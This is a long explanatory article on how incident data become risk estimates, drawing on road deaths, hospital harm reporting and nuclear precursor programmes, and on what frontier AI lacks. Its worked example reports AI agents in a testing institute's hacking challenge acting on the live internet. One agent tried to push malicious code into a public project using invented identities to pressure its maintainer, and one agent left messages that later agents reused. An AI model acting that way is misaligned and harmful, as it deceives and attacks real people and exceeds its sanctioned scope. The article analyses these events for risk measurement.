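# Institutions that turn incident data into risk estimates, and why frontier AI lacks them

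## What does it take to put a number on a risk?

A risk estimate is the probability or frequency of a defined harm over a defined amount of activity, with some account of how uncertain the figure is. Examples are deaths per hundred million miles driven and the chance per year that a reactor core melts. Industries that can cause serious accidents have spent decades learning to produce such estimates, and they rely heavily on records to do it. A feedback institution is the body, or set of linked bodies, that collects reports of what went wrong, relates them to how much driving, flying or power generation took place, publishes the result and corrects it as new reports arrive.

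Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents that run on them, has only the beginnings of an institution that turns incident data into risk estimates. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry association, says the field is still in the early stages of building channels for sharing safety information, and names aviation and nuclear energy as industries it can learn from.

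### Risk as a list of scenarios

Before anyone can estimate a risk they need to know what sort of thing they are estimating. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition that AI researchers still use. A risk analysis, they proposed, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Each answer fills one line of a table, with a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the whole table:

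$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

A hazard, by contrast, is a source of danger, regardless of how likely it is to cause harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner.

They also objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". It gives a single expected loss, so a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equals one certain death, though most people would want to know which one they faced. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the full table, or a curve drawn from it showing, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

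Nobody can list every scenario, and critics had already made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American study of nuclear accident risk. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding one more line to the table for everything the analysts had not thought of, then asking what evidence bears on its probability. At least one piece of evidence is always available, which is that none of those unlisted scenarios has happened yet. This evidence is stronger the longer people have been running and watching the system, which is one reason records of uneventful operation matter.

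### Why a count of accidents is not enough

In 2024, 6,228 motorcyclists died on American roads, 16 percent of all traffic deaths, according to *Motorcycles* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The count alone understates the risk of riding, because motorcycles covered only 0.7 percent of the miles travelled. Motorcyclists died at a rate of 28.00 per 100 million vehicle miles, almost 27 times the rate of 1.05 for people in passenger cars.

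The denominator is the exposure, the amount of activity in which incidents could have occurred. Per 100,000 registered vehicles, the same fact sheet puts the motorcycle death rate at 67.25 and the passenger car rate at 10.81, a ratio of just over six. This comparison and the per-mile comparison are both correct. They differ because the average motorcycle covers roughly 2,400 miles a year and the average car more than 10,000, which can be calculated by dividing each type's death rate per vehicle by its death rate per mile. A person deciding how to make a particular journey should look at the rate per mile, while an insurer selling annual policies may care more about the rate per vehicle.

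Whether a risk appears to rise or fall can depend on the choice of denominator. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimated number of injured motorcyclists rose by 5.2 percent. Injuries per 100,000 registered motorcycles also rose, from 868 to 938, but injuries per 100 million miles fell from 409 to 391.

Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026), an opinion piece by a professor of management, considers what it would mean if reported AI harms doubled in a year. The systems might be failing more often, people might be detecting or reporting more of the harms, or twice as many people might be using the systems. The count alone cannot show which explanation is right. Santoro makes an exception for self-driving cars, because companies and regulators know how many miles the cars have driven. For AI in hospitals, he finds several possible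 denominators, including the number of system outputs, clinical decisions that draw on an output, and patient encounters in which the system is active. Each would give a different rate for the same set of harms.

### Base rates, near misses and precursors

The figure of 28 deaths per 100 million miles is a base rate, the frequency of an event in a population of comparable cases before considering the details of any one case. A sober, licensed rider with a helmet would adjust it downwards, but adjusting it properly takes more exposure data. NHTSA reports that 26 percent of the motorcycle riders who died in 2024 had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or higher. Estimating how dangerous it is to ride at or above that level would also require knowing how many miles people ride that way.

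Road deaths are common enough to count, but disasters such as reactor meltdowns are so rare that analysts have to learn from lesser events. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit, though laws and reporting schemes define it differently. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as a car skidding through a red light when the junction happens to be empty. A precursor is an event that completes part of a known path to a serious accident, so analysts can estimate the chance of the remaining steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has looked for precursors systematically since 1979. When something goes wrong at a plant, NRC staff calculate the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage, and they count it as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million.

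To do that, the staff need a model of how reactor accidents unfold. Without one, they may still learn from a near miss, but nobody can say how close it came to an accident. AI lacks even good records to work from. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that near misses and precursors to the catastrophes that most concern them are poorly documented.

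### The six tasks of a feedback institution

Turning events into a number people can rely on takes six kinds of work. American road statistics illustrate most of them.

1. Detect and report. Someone has to notice the event and pass it on. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a personal essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until the day of a puncture. People also need a reason to speak up, and some industries offer a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use information reported in good faith against the reporter, within stated limits. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that without such protection AI companies may have strong reasons to keep quiet.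 If this task fails, an absence of reports could mean safety or silence.

2. Verify and classify. Staff check that the event happened and file it under a definition that stays put. NHTSA's census of fatal crashes includes a death only if it follows a crash on a public road within 30 days. In 2022 the agency stopped counting motorised bicycles as motorcycles, and it published the number of deaths involved (43 in 2021) so that readers could allow for the change. Where nobody does this, a trend in the data may be nothing more than a change in the bookkeeping.

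3. Measure exposure. A different agency, the Federal Highway Administration, estimates how far Americans drive. In NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the projected death toll of 36,640 is about 12 percent higher than the toll in 2014. The rate per 100 million miles hardly differs, at 1.10 against 1.08, so most of the increase goes with extra driving. With no measure of exposure there are only counts, and a growing industry will tend to look as if it is getting more dangerous.

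4. Analyse. Investigators look for causes, and statisticians turn counts and exposure into rates with a range of uncertainty. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, includes the investigation of root causes and early warning of larger harms among its reasons for wanting AI incident reporting. An institution that collects without analysing has a pile of anecdotes, and operators may go on repeating an accident whose cause was sitting in the files.

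5. Publish. Other operators can then learn from accidents they did not have, and outsiders can test the numbers. Secrecy confines each lesson to one company and leaves everyone else to take its estimates on trust. There is a real case for holding some things back, since a detailed account of how an AI system helped an attacker might help the next one, and participants in the workshop favoured tiers of disclosure, with the sensitive detail going only to trusted technical bodies.

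6. Revise estimates and practice. NHTSA publishes an early projection of each year's deaths and then replaces it, over about two years, with counts from fuller records. The revision also has to reach the people who design, operate and regulate the system, or the whole exercise produces an archive and no safety. For AI, the workshop participants generally wanted new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a novel kind of attack, to trigger revisions, because a fixed calendar alone could leave an estimate badly out of date.

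### Who wants such numbers for frontier AI

The most direct use of a risk estimate is in deciding whether to release a model. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The thresholds that companies have since published mostly concern what a model can do, which is a hazard in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. A company that knows its model can write working malware still doesn't know how many people would use it for that, against whom, or how much damage they would do.

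Developers could also use risk estimates to compare safeguards. If closer monitoring of users and stricter limits on an agent's access cost about the same, estimates would help a developer choose the one that prevents more harm. Insurers need some idea of expected claims before they can set a premium. Santoro reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI-related claims.

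The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues observe, does not define those methods. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit those risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Other fields have such limits. The former ExxonMobil engineer puts the highest routinely accepted risk from a single source in oil and gas at very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death per year, and gives NASA's limit for a crewed mission as a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew.

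These uses require different levels of accuracy. Choosing between two safeguards may only require ranking them correctly, even if both estimates are off by a factor of ten. Deciding whether a model's risk is below a release threshold requires more accuracy. An estimate that covers only the scenarios somebody thought to model is likely to be too low, so a developer that relies on it could release a model it should hold back.

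### The thesis and its rivals

The case for feedback institutions is that reliable risk estimates depend on standing bodies that carry out the six tasks year after year. The main argument for this is that estimates need to be checked against what happens. Actuaries can compare a model of flood risk with the record of floods, and change the model if it did badly. Jackson and colleagues point out that people who model catastrophic AI risks have no such test, because the catastrophes have not happened and the lesser events that might serve as proxies are poorly recorded. Good records take a long time to build, and somebody has to keep the definitions consistent and the reports coming in throughout. NHTSA's data on road deaths go back to 1975, and a series of short research projects probably could not have produced them.

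The thesis allows for putting a number on a risk without data. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the measurable result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which anyone may hold about an event that has never occurred. They define the scale by imagining a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing number 632 or lower. In their view, probability is the only thing to use when data are insufficient. So somebody can always write down a figure for an AI catastrophe, and the dispute is over whether anyone could find out that the figure was wrong.

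One rival view is that structured expert judgement, in which a facilitator obtains probabilities from specialists under agreed rules, can substitute for missing incident data. Another is that society should handle some risks through fixed safety requirements, which a system must meet whatever the estimated probability of disaster. Both approaches leave some room for feedback institutions. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed estimates without prior data to calibrate on, and Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine fixed requirements with probabilities. But the argument for relying on fixed requirements instead of estimates has some force when events are rare enough, because, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, the estimates may then span too broad a range to provide a clear threshold.

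## How is a set of incident reports turned into a probability?

The arithmetic starts from a count of events, $k$, and the exposure in which they happened, $T$. The simplest estimate of the rate, for which statisticians use the Greek letter lambda, is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{k}{T}$$

The hat marks an estimate of the true rate, which nobody knows. In an example from NRC teaching slides, a nuclear plant lost its connection to the electricity grid once in 9.2 years, so its estimated rate is 1/9.2, or 0.109 losses per year.

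To get a probability, one also has to choose a period, $t$. The chance of at least one event in that period is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718. At 0.109 losses per year, the plant has a 66 percent chance of losing the grid at least once in ten years. The formula assumes that events happen independently of one another and that the rate stays constant. Real incidents often break both assumptions.

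### Estimating from very few events

One event is weak evidence. If the plant had lost grid power a month after the records ended, $k/T$ would have been zero, even though the plant would have been just as vulnerable.

Bayesian estimation handles this by treating the rate itself as uncertain. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution of belief over possible rates, and gives more weight to the rates that would best explain the data. The result is the posterior. For event rates the convenient prior is a Gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive numbers with two settings, $a$ and $b$, and a mean of $a/b$. Roughly speaking, the prior is worth $a$ events in $b$ units of exposure. Leaving out constants, the update is

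$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda} \times \lambda^{k}e^{-T\lambda} = \lambda^{a+k-1}e^{-(b+T)\lambda}$$

The left side is the prior times the probability of seeing $k$ events in exposure $T$ if the true rate were $\lambda$. The right side is another Gamma distribution, with $a+k$ in place of $a$ and $b+T$ in place of $b$. So the analyst only has to add the new events to the old ones and the new exposure to the old exposure.

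Analysts with no background information often use the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an event and no exposure to the data. The posterior is then Gamma$(k+0.5,\,T)$, with a mean of $(k+0.5)/T$. For the plant, that gives 1.5/9.2, or 0.163 losses per year. The 95 percent interval, which holds 95 percent of the posterior probability, runs from about 0.012 to 0.51. The top is more than forty times the bottom because one event gives little information about the rate.

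### When nothing has happened yet

With no events at all, one can still ask how high the rate could be before a clean record became surprising. The probability of no events in exposure $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for the rate gives

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Here $\ln$ is the natural logarithm, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996, or about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons as $3/n$ for $n$ patients, when $n$ is above 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a complication rate of 6 percent. By the same rule, a developer would need three million runs without a disaster to show, from those runs alone, that an agent causes one less than once in a million runs.

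The rule gives an upper bound, and treating it as an estimate can lead to bad choices. If one safeguard failed once in 50 trials and another never failed in 50, someone who uses $k/n$ for the first and $3/n$ for the second will score them at 2 percent and 6 percent, and choose the one that failed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several bounds. If three tools each have 100 uses and no failures, each has a bound of 3 percent, and adding the bounds gives 9 percent for a job that uses each tool once. But the three true rates are unlikely to all be near their upper limits, and a proper calculation with a flat prior (one that treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand) puts the 95 percent bound on the total at about 6.3 percent.

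When no events have occurred, a Bayesian estimate depends mostly on the prior. The Jeffreys prior gives a mean of $0.5/T$ and a flat prior gives $1/T$, although both are supposed to represent having no information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that such priors can lead to conflicting advice, and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions. It recommends putting whatever the analyst does know into the prior and using the whole posterior distribution. This is good advice for analysts who have relevant knowledge, which usually comes from the record of similar systems.

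### Borrowing from similar systems

A hierarchical model pools the records of several systems without pretending that they are identical. It has two levels:

$$\lambda_i \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad k_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i T_i)$$

Each system $i$ has its own true rate $\lambda_i$, drawn from a distribution that the whole group shares, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the settings of that distribution. The count $k_i$ then varies by chance around $\lambda_i T_i$, the number of events one would expect in that system's exposure $T_i$. The Poisson distribution is the standard description of such counts. The analyst fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the records of the whole group, and the estimate for a single system becomes

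$$\frac{\alpha + k_i}{\beta + T_i}$$

The more alike the systems turn out to be, the larger $\beta$ will be, and the closer each estimate will move to the group average instead of depending on the system's own record.

The NRC example simplifies the calculation by fixing the group distribution in advance, as Gamma(1.58, 43.96 years) for the whole industry, with a mean of 0.036 grid losses per year. Adding the plant's single event and 9.2 years gives Gamma(2.58, 53.16 years), with a mean of 0.049 and a 95 percent interval from about 0.008 to 0.12. The industry's experience gets 83 percent of the weight and the plant's own gets 17 percent. Compared with the estimate from the plant's data alone, the chance of losing the grid at least once in ten years falls from 66 percent to about 38 percent, and the interval is much narrower.

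The gain depends on the plant belonging in the group: before seeing the data, the analyst should have no particular reason to expect it to be better or worse than the others. A poorly chosen group gives a precise but wrong estimate. Engineers can check whether two plants have similar grid connections and backup supplies, but judging how alike two AI models are is much harder.

### A worked case: 122 agent runs

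In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks 122 times, using AI agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

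The share of runs with an unsanctioned action, $\hat p$, is 10/122, or 8.2 percent. Each run either contained such an action or did not, so one can put a range around the share with the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, 122, and $z$ is 1.96, the value for 95 percent confidence. The interval is 4.5 to 14.4 percent, and a more cautious method gives roughly 4 to 15 percent.

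The 19 actions are the wrong count to start from, because dividing them by 122 runs gives the average number of actions per run (0.16), not the probability that a run goes wrong. Using the larger count would also make the estimate look more certain than it is. AISI says the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. For example, an agent that has decided to trick a maintainer may open two accounts and send a message, adding three entries to the catalogue from one decision.

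Even the ten runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If this and similar links meant that the 122 runs held only as much information as 61 independent runs, the interval would widen to about 3.6 to 18 percent. The halving is an illustrative guess, because AISI's summary doesn't contain enough detail to calculate how much information was actually lost.

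The figure of 8.2 percent is also an average over very different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

Had AISI used Mythos 5 for every run, the headline share might have been around 21 percent. Without Mythos 5 it would have been 1 in 79. (For the 44 clean runs, the rule of three gives a bound of 6.8 percent, a little below the table's 8 percent, because it puts the whole 5 percent chance of error on the upper side.)

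None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. The overall probability of an unsanctioned action, $A$, depends on the conditions, $c$, in which people run the agents:

$$P(A) = \sum_c P(A \mid c)\,P(c)$$

$P(A \mid c)$ is the probability of the action under one set of conditions, $P(c)$ is the share of all runs that take place under them, and the sum covers every set of conditions. AISI measured $P(A \mid c)$ for a single, unusual set. It had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made success appear impossible unless the agent went beyond the intended scope. Customers can't buy the models in these configurations, so for ordinary use $P(c)$ is close to zero. AISI did not measure the probabilities that matter for ordinary use. They may well be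 much lower, but there is no scaling factor for converting 8.2 percent into any of them. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The figure is more relevant to other evaluators, since AISI describes these test settings as common practice.

The denominator also depends on how AISI chose the runs. It reviewed all 122, which is much better than counting alerts, but it chose this batch because a security alert had gone off during one of the runs. If AISI had earlier carried out 1,000 comparable runs with no such actions, for example, the share would be 10 in 1,122, or 0.9 percent. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed, which could raise or lower the estimate.

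### Harm that nobody reports

Most incident collections have no equivalent of AISI's full review. They hold whatever somebody chose to send in. If people report a fraction $r$ of all events, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{k}{rT}$$

Estimating $r$ is hard because it requires a separate count that includes events nobody reported. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Levinson, 2012) used such a count for American hospitals. Levinson was inspector general of the US health department, and for an earlier study his office had drawn a random sample of 780 patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. Nurses and then physicians reviewed their records and identified 302 events in which medical care harmed a patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained those events, and received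 answers about 293 of them. The systems had captured 40 of the 293, or 13.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 10.0 to 18.4 percent.

A hospital that reported 4 harms per 1,000 patient-days would therefore actually have had about 29, if it was typical. Given the interval on the capture rate alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 22 to 40.

The correction fails for particular kinds of harm. Staff had reported all 5 of the injuries from falls in the sample, and none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Multiplying the reports by 7.3, the inverse of 13.7 percent, would give an estimate of 36 fall injuries and no fluid cases. Even among the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death, staff had reported only 2. An analyst would need a separate capture rate for each kind of event, but most kinds appeared only a few times. Levinson also acknowledged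 that hospitals may have withheld some reports or lost them in the two years before his office asked, which would make the measured capture rate too low and the correction too large.

Hospital administrators thought that in 62 percent of all the events, staff had not seen the harm as something to report, often because nobody had made an obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. None of the hospitals where Levinson's office interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report.

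If under-reporting is this common, a rise in reports could mean more harm or just better reporting. The same office's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals had failed to capture 49 percent of 266 harm events and that the status of another 16 percent was unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. That leaves 35 percent that they had definitely captured. The share of Medicare patients who suffered harm had barely changed, from 27 percent in October 2008 to a quarter in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. If the capture rate really rose from 14 to 35 percent, the number of reports would be about two and a half times as high, even though patients were no worse off.

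It would be rash to take this comparison at face value, because the later study counted other surveillance systems as well as incident reports, and HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* describes the results as similar to those of more than a decade earlier. But the same arithmetic applies to any scheme that improves its reporting. A training campaign or a new safe harbour can make incidents appear to rise when only reporting has increased. Ten of the administrators in Levinson's study said they had trouble interpreting their own data for similar reasons.

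Tracking only the gravest events may not settle the question, at least in hospitals, because even those can go unreported. Only 2 of the 18 in Levinson's sample were reported. Many hospital patients are already very ill, so a death may not look like an incident. Repeating the independent review at intervals is more reliable, but it costs far more than counting reports.

Each step between the event and the national database loses more cases. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed the 94 events that hospitals had captured in the later study. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, and the hospitals reported 5. A government database built from those reports would contain about 2 percent of the 266 harms. Much of that loss occurs because the rules did not require hospitals to report most of the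 events.

Automated monitoring would avoid some of the human causes of under-reporting in AI systems, but it also misses incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent. Anyone who counted only the monitors' alerts would need to multiply that count by about 1.6 to include the incidents people reported, and by more to include any that neither people nor monitors noticed.

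### Definitions, duplicates and the news

The count in AISI's case is 19 if we count actions, 10 if we count runs, and 1 if we count the security incident AISI declared. If an incident must involve actual harm, the count is probably zero, because AISI found no evidence that the actions caused any. Sidhu and colleagues find that current definitions differ on these points. Some include near misses and others do not, and it remains unsettled whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many.

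When a definition changes halfway through a series, the standard remedy is to classify one year's events under both definitions. If the old one gives 80 incidents and the new one 120, the analyst multiplies the earlier counts by 1.5. This assumes that the ratio was the same in earlier years, which is doubtful if the kinds of incident were also changing. Reclassifying the old events one by one is better but requires detailed records. For 21 of the 40 reported events in Levinson's study, the hospitals no longer had the full report and often supplied little more than the type of event and the date. For AI, keeping categories stable also conflicts with keeping them useful. In an example from Sidhu and colleagues, most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme that sorts them by technology and predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

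Duplicate reports inflate the count, and staff can remove many of them by matching dates, places and systems. Matching fails when reports are vague or anonymous, and if it is too eager it merges separate events. Duplicates between two databases have one good use, which is to estimate what both have missed. If one database holds $n_1$ incidents, another holds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

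$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 50, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 150 (60 × 50 ÷ 20), although the two databases together contain only 90. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It requires the databases to collect incidents independently, but public AI databases rely heavily on media reports. If both draw on the same newspapers, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small.

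Reliance on the news also distorts the mixture of incidents. A chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to be recorded than one that gives a thousand people slightly wrong advice about their pensions. An analyst could weight each report by the inverse of its chance of coverage, so that an event with a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20, but nobody knows those chances, and they change as journalists lose interest in a familiar kind of failure. Weighting also can't account for events that had no chance of coverage. It is safer to count only a narrow class of events that the press nearly always covers, and to apply the result only to that class.

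### Systems that change during the count

Every formula so far assumes that $\lambda$ is constant. If a developer updates the system while analysts are counting, $k/T$ is an average over versions, some of which are no longer in use. The *NUREG Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an NRC manual, covers this kind of problem in a separate chapter on trends and ageing. Analysts can let the rate vary over time, or they can split the record by version. Splitting works better when the changes are abrupt, but it leaves less data for each estimate. Six thousand runs of one unchanged system without an incident give an upper bound of 0.05 percent. If those runs were divided equally among six successive versions, the bound for the newest version would be 0.3 percent.

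A compromise is to use the older versions as a prior but discount them, for instance by counting each old event and each old run as a tenth of a new one. This works to the extent that the new version resembles the old ones, and analysts have to choose the discount by judgement because the data needed to check it seldom arrive in time. Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian updating has the advantage of also using results from capability tests and red-team exercises (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), which are available before a new version has any incident record. They also observe that classical methods assume analysts can specify the ways a system might fail. An older model may have avoided some kind of failure only because it was not capable of it, in which case its clean runs are no evidence about whether its successor will avoid it too. AISI had judged open internet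 access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and by its own account did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

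## How did nuclear power come to estimate the frequency of reactor accidents?

The US government published an estimate of the probability of a core melt before one had happened at any large commercial reactor in the country. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most of the institutions that now collect evidence on such estimates were created later, in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

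Until then, regulators had mostly not used probabilities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they relied on cautious design, several layers of protection, and a list of accidents that every plant had to be able to withstand. A 1957 government study estimated how much damage a large accident could do, but at the time nobody thought it was possible to estimate how likely one was.

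### Splitting an accident into parts

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the Reactor Safety Study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) explained in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the only direct evidence was that no core had melted in several hundred reactor-years. By the rule of three, 300 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only rates above 1 in 100 per reactor-year, which is 200 times the study's estimate.

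The study's team therefore split the accident into smaller events that engineers knew more about, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The NRC describes the study as the first full-scope use of this method, called probabilistic risk assessment.

The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of grid power, and follows it forwards through each safeguard that might work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a cooling system that does not run, and traces it back to the smaller faults that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of these faults if they must all occur to cause the failure, and adds them, as an approximation, if any one is enough.

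Take a plant with two emergency diesel generators. Suppose that each has a 1 in 50 chance of failing when the grid goes down, and that if both fail, operators have a 90 percent chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. With the industry average of 0.036 grid losses per year from the NRC's teaching example, the frequency of core damage by this route is

$$0.036 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}$$

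or about 1 in 700,000 per year. Adding up the routes gives the plant's core-damage frequency. Lewis and colleagues noted that a real plant may have billions of possible routes, so analysts have to choose which ones to follow.

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 assumes that the generators fail independently. But a single batch of bad fuel could stop both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 5 percent of generator failures have a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the frequency rises to about 1 in 200,000 per year. A small error in the share of common-cause failures can therefore change the estimate more than a large error in either generator's failure rate.

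For some components, the team had failure records from reactors or similar equipment elsewhere. For others, it used simplified models, engineering opinion and, as a last resort, subjective judgement. Lewis and colleagues did not object to using judgement. They pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective but match the results remarkably well in the long run. But handicappers see thousands of races, and nobody on the study's team had seen a large reactor melt down.

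### The dispute over the uncertainty

Lewis and colleagues considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The study had already used it to identify a check valve problem as the largest contributor to meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978. But they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they were sure that its stated uncertainty was far too small.

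The study erred in both directions. It gave operators little credit for improvising, as they had at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, after an engineer looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to the control cables. But it may have underestimated common-cause failures, and the committee was not convinced by its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added negligible risk. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

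The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and accepted that the peer review had been inadequate. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the utilities, defended the study's numbers in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. It argued that the study had most likely overestimated the risk, and had at worst underestimated it by a factor of less than four. In that worst case, the chance of a core melt would be no more than about 1 in 5,000 per year.

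The committee also complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect one of the study's main conclusions, that small leaks of cooling water and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. It recommended that analysts examine precursors as they occurred. An important precursor had occurred a year before the committee reported in September 1978.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the supply of water to a steam generator. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened nine times and stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve, but a gauge the operators relied on showed the water level rising, and they shut off the emergency pumps. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and the operators closed a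 backup valve after about 20 minutes, before the fuel was damaged.

Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and was running at almost full power. The operators again trusted the gauge and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve, and about half of the core melted.

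The President's Commission on the accident found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded warnings that operators needed clearer instructions for this situation. A senior engineer at the company had warned of the problem 13 months earlier, and the commission concluded that acting on his warning could have prevented the accident. Such relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants nine times before, but the company had not told its customers.

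People had detected and reported the problem, but nobody then made sure that operators at other plants learned about it and changed what they did.

It's less clear that a risk estimate would have helped. The NRC now puts the September 1977 event's chance of ending in core damage at 1 in 1,000. Seven other American events that year scored as high or higher, including one at the same plant three months later, when a test found that neither emergency feedwater pump worked (3 in 100). Ranking the year's events by probability would have put the forerunner of Three Mile Island joint last among these eight. It was important because operators elsewhere were likely to misread the gauge in the same way, and noticing that required studying what the operators at this plant had done.

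### Who collects what

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme grew out of the Lewis committee's recommendation and an inquiry into Three Mile Island. The inquiry called on both the utilities and the regulator to evaluate operating experience systematically. When the NRC's commissioners moved the programme to the research office in 1998, they insisted that its work remain independent of licensing. This independence matters because staff who have approved a plant's design may be reluctant to find that the plant nearly failed.

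The programme gets most of its events from licensee event reports. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.73, requires plant operators to send the NRC a written report, normally within 60 days, after events such as an unplanned shutdown or the loss of a safety system. Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports, and NRC analysts run the events that may matter through a computer model of the plant.

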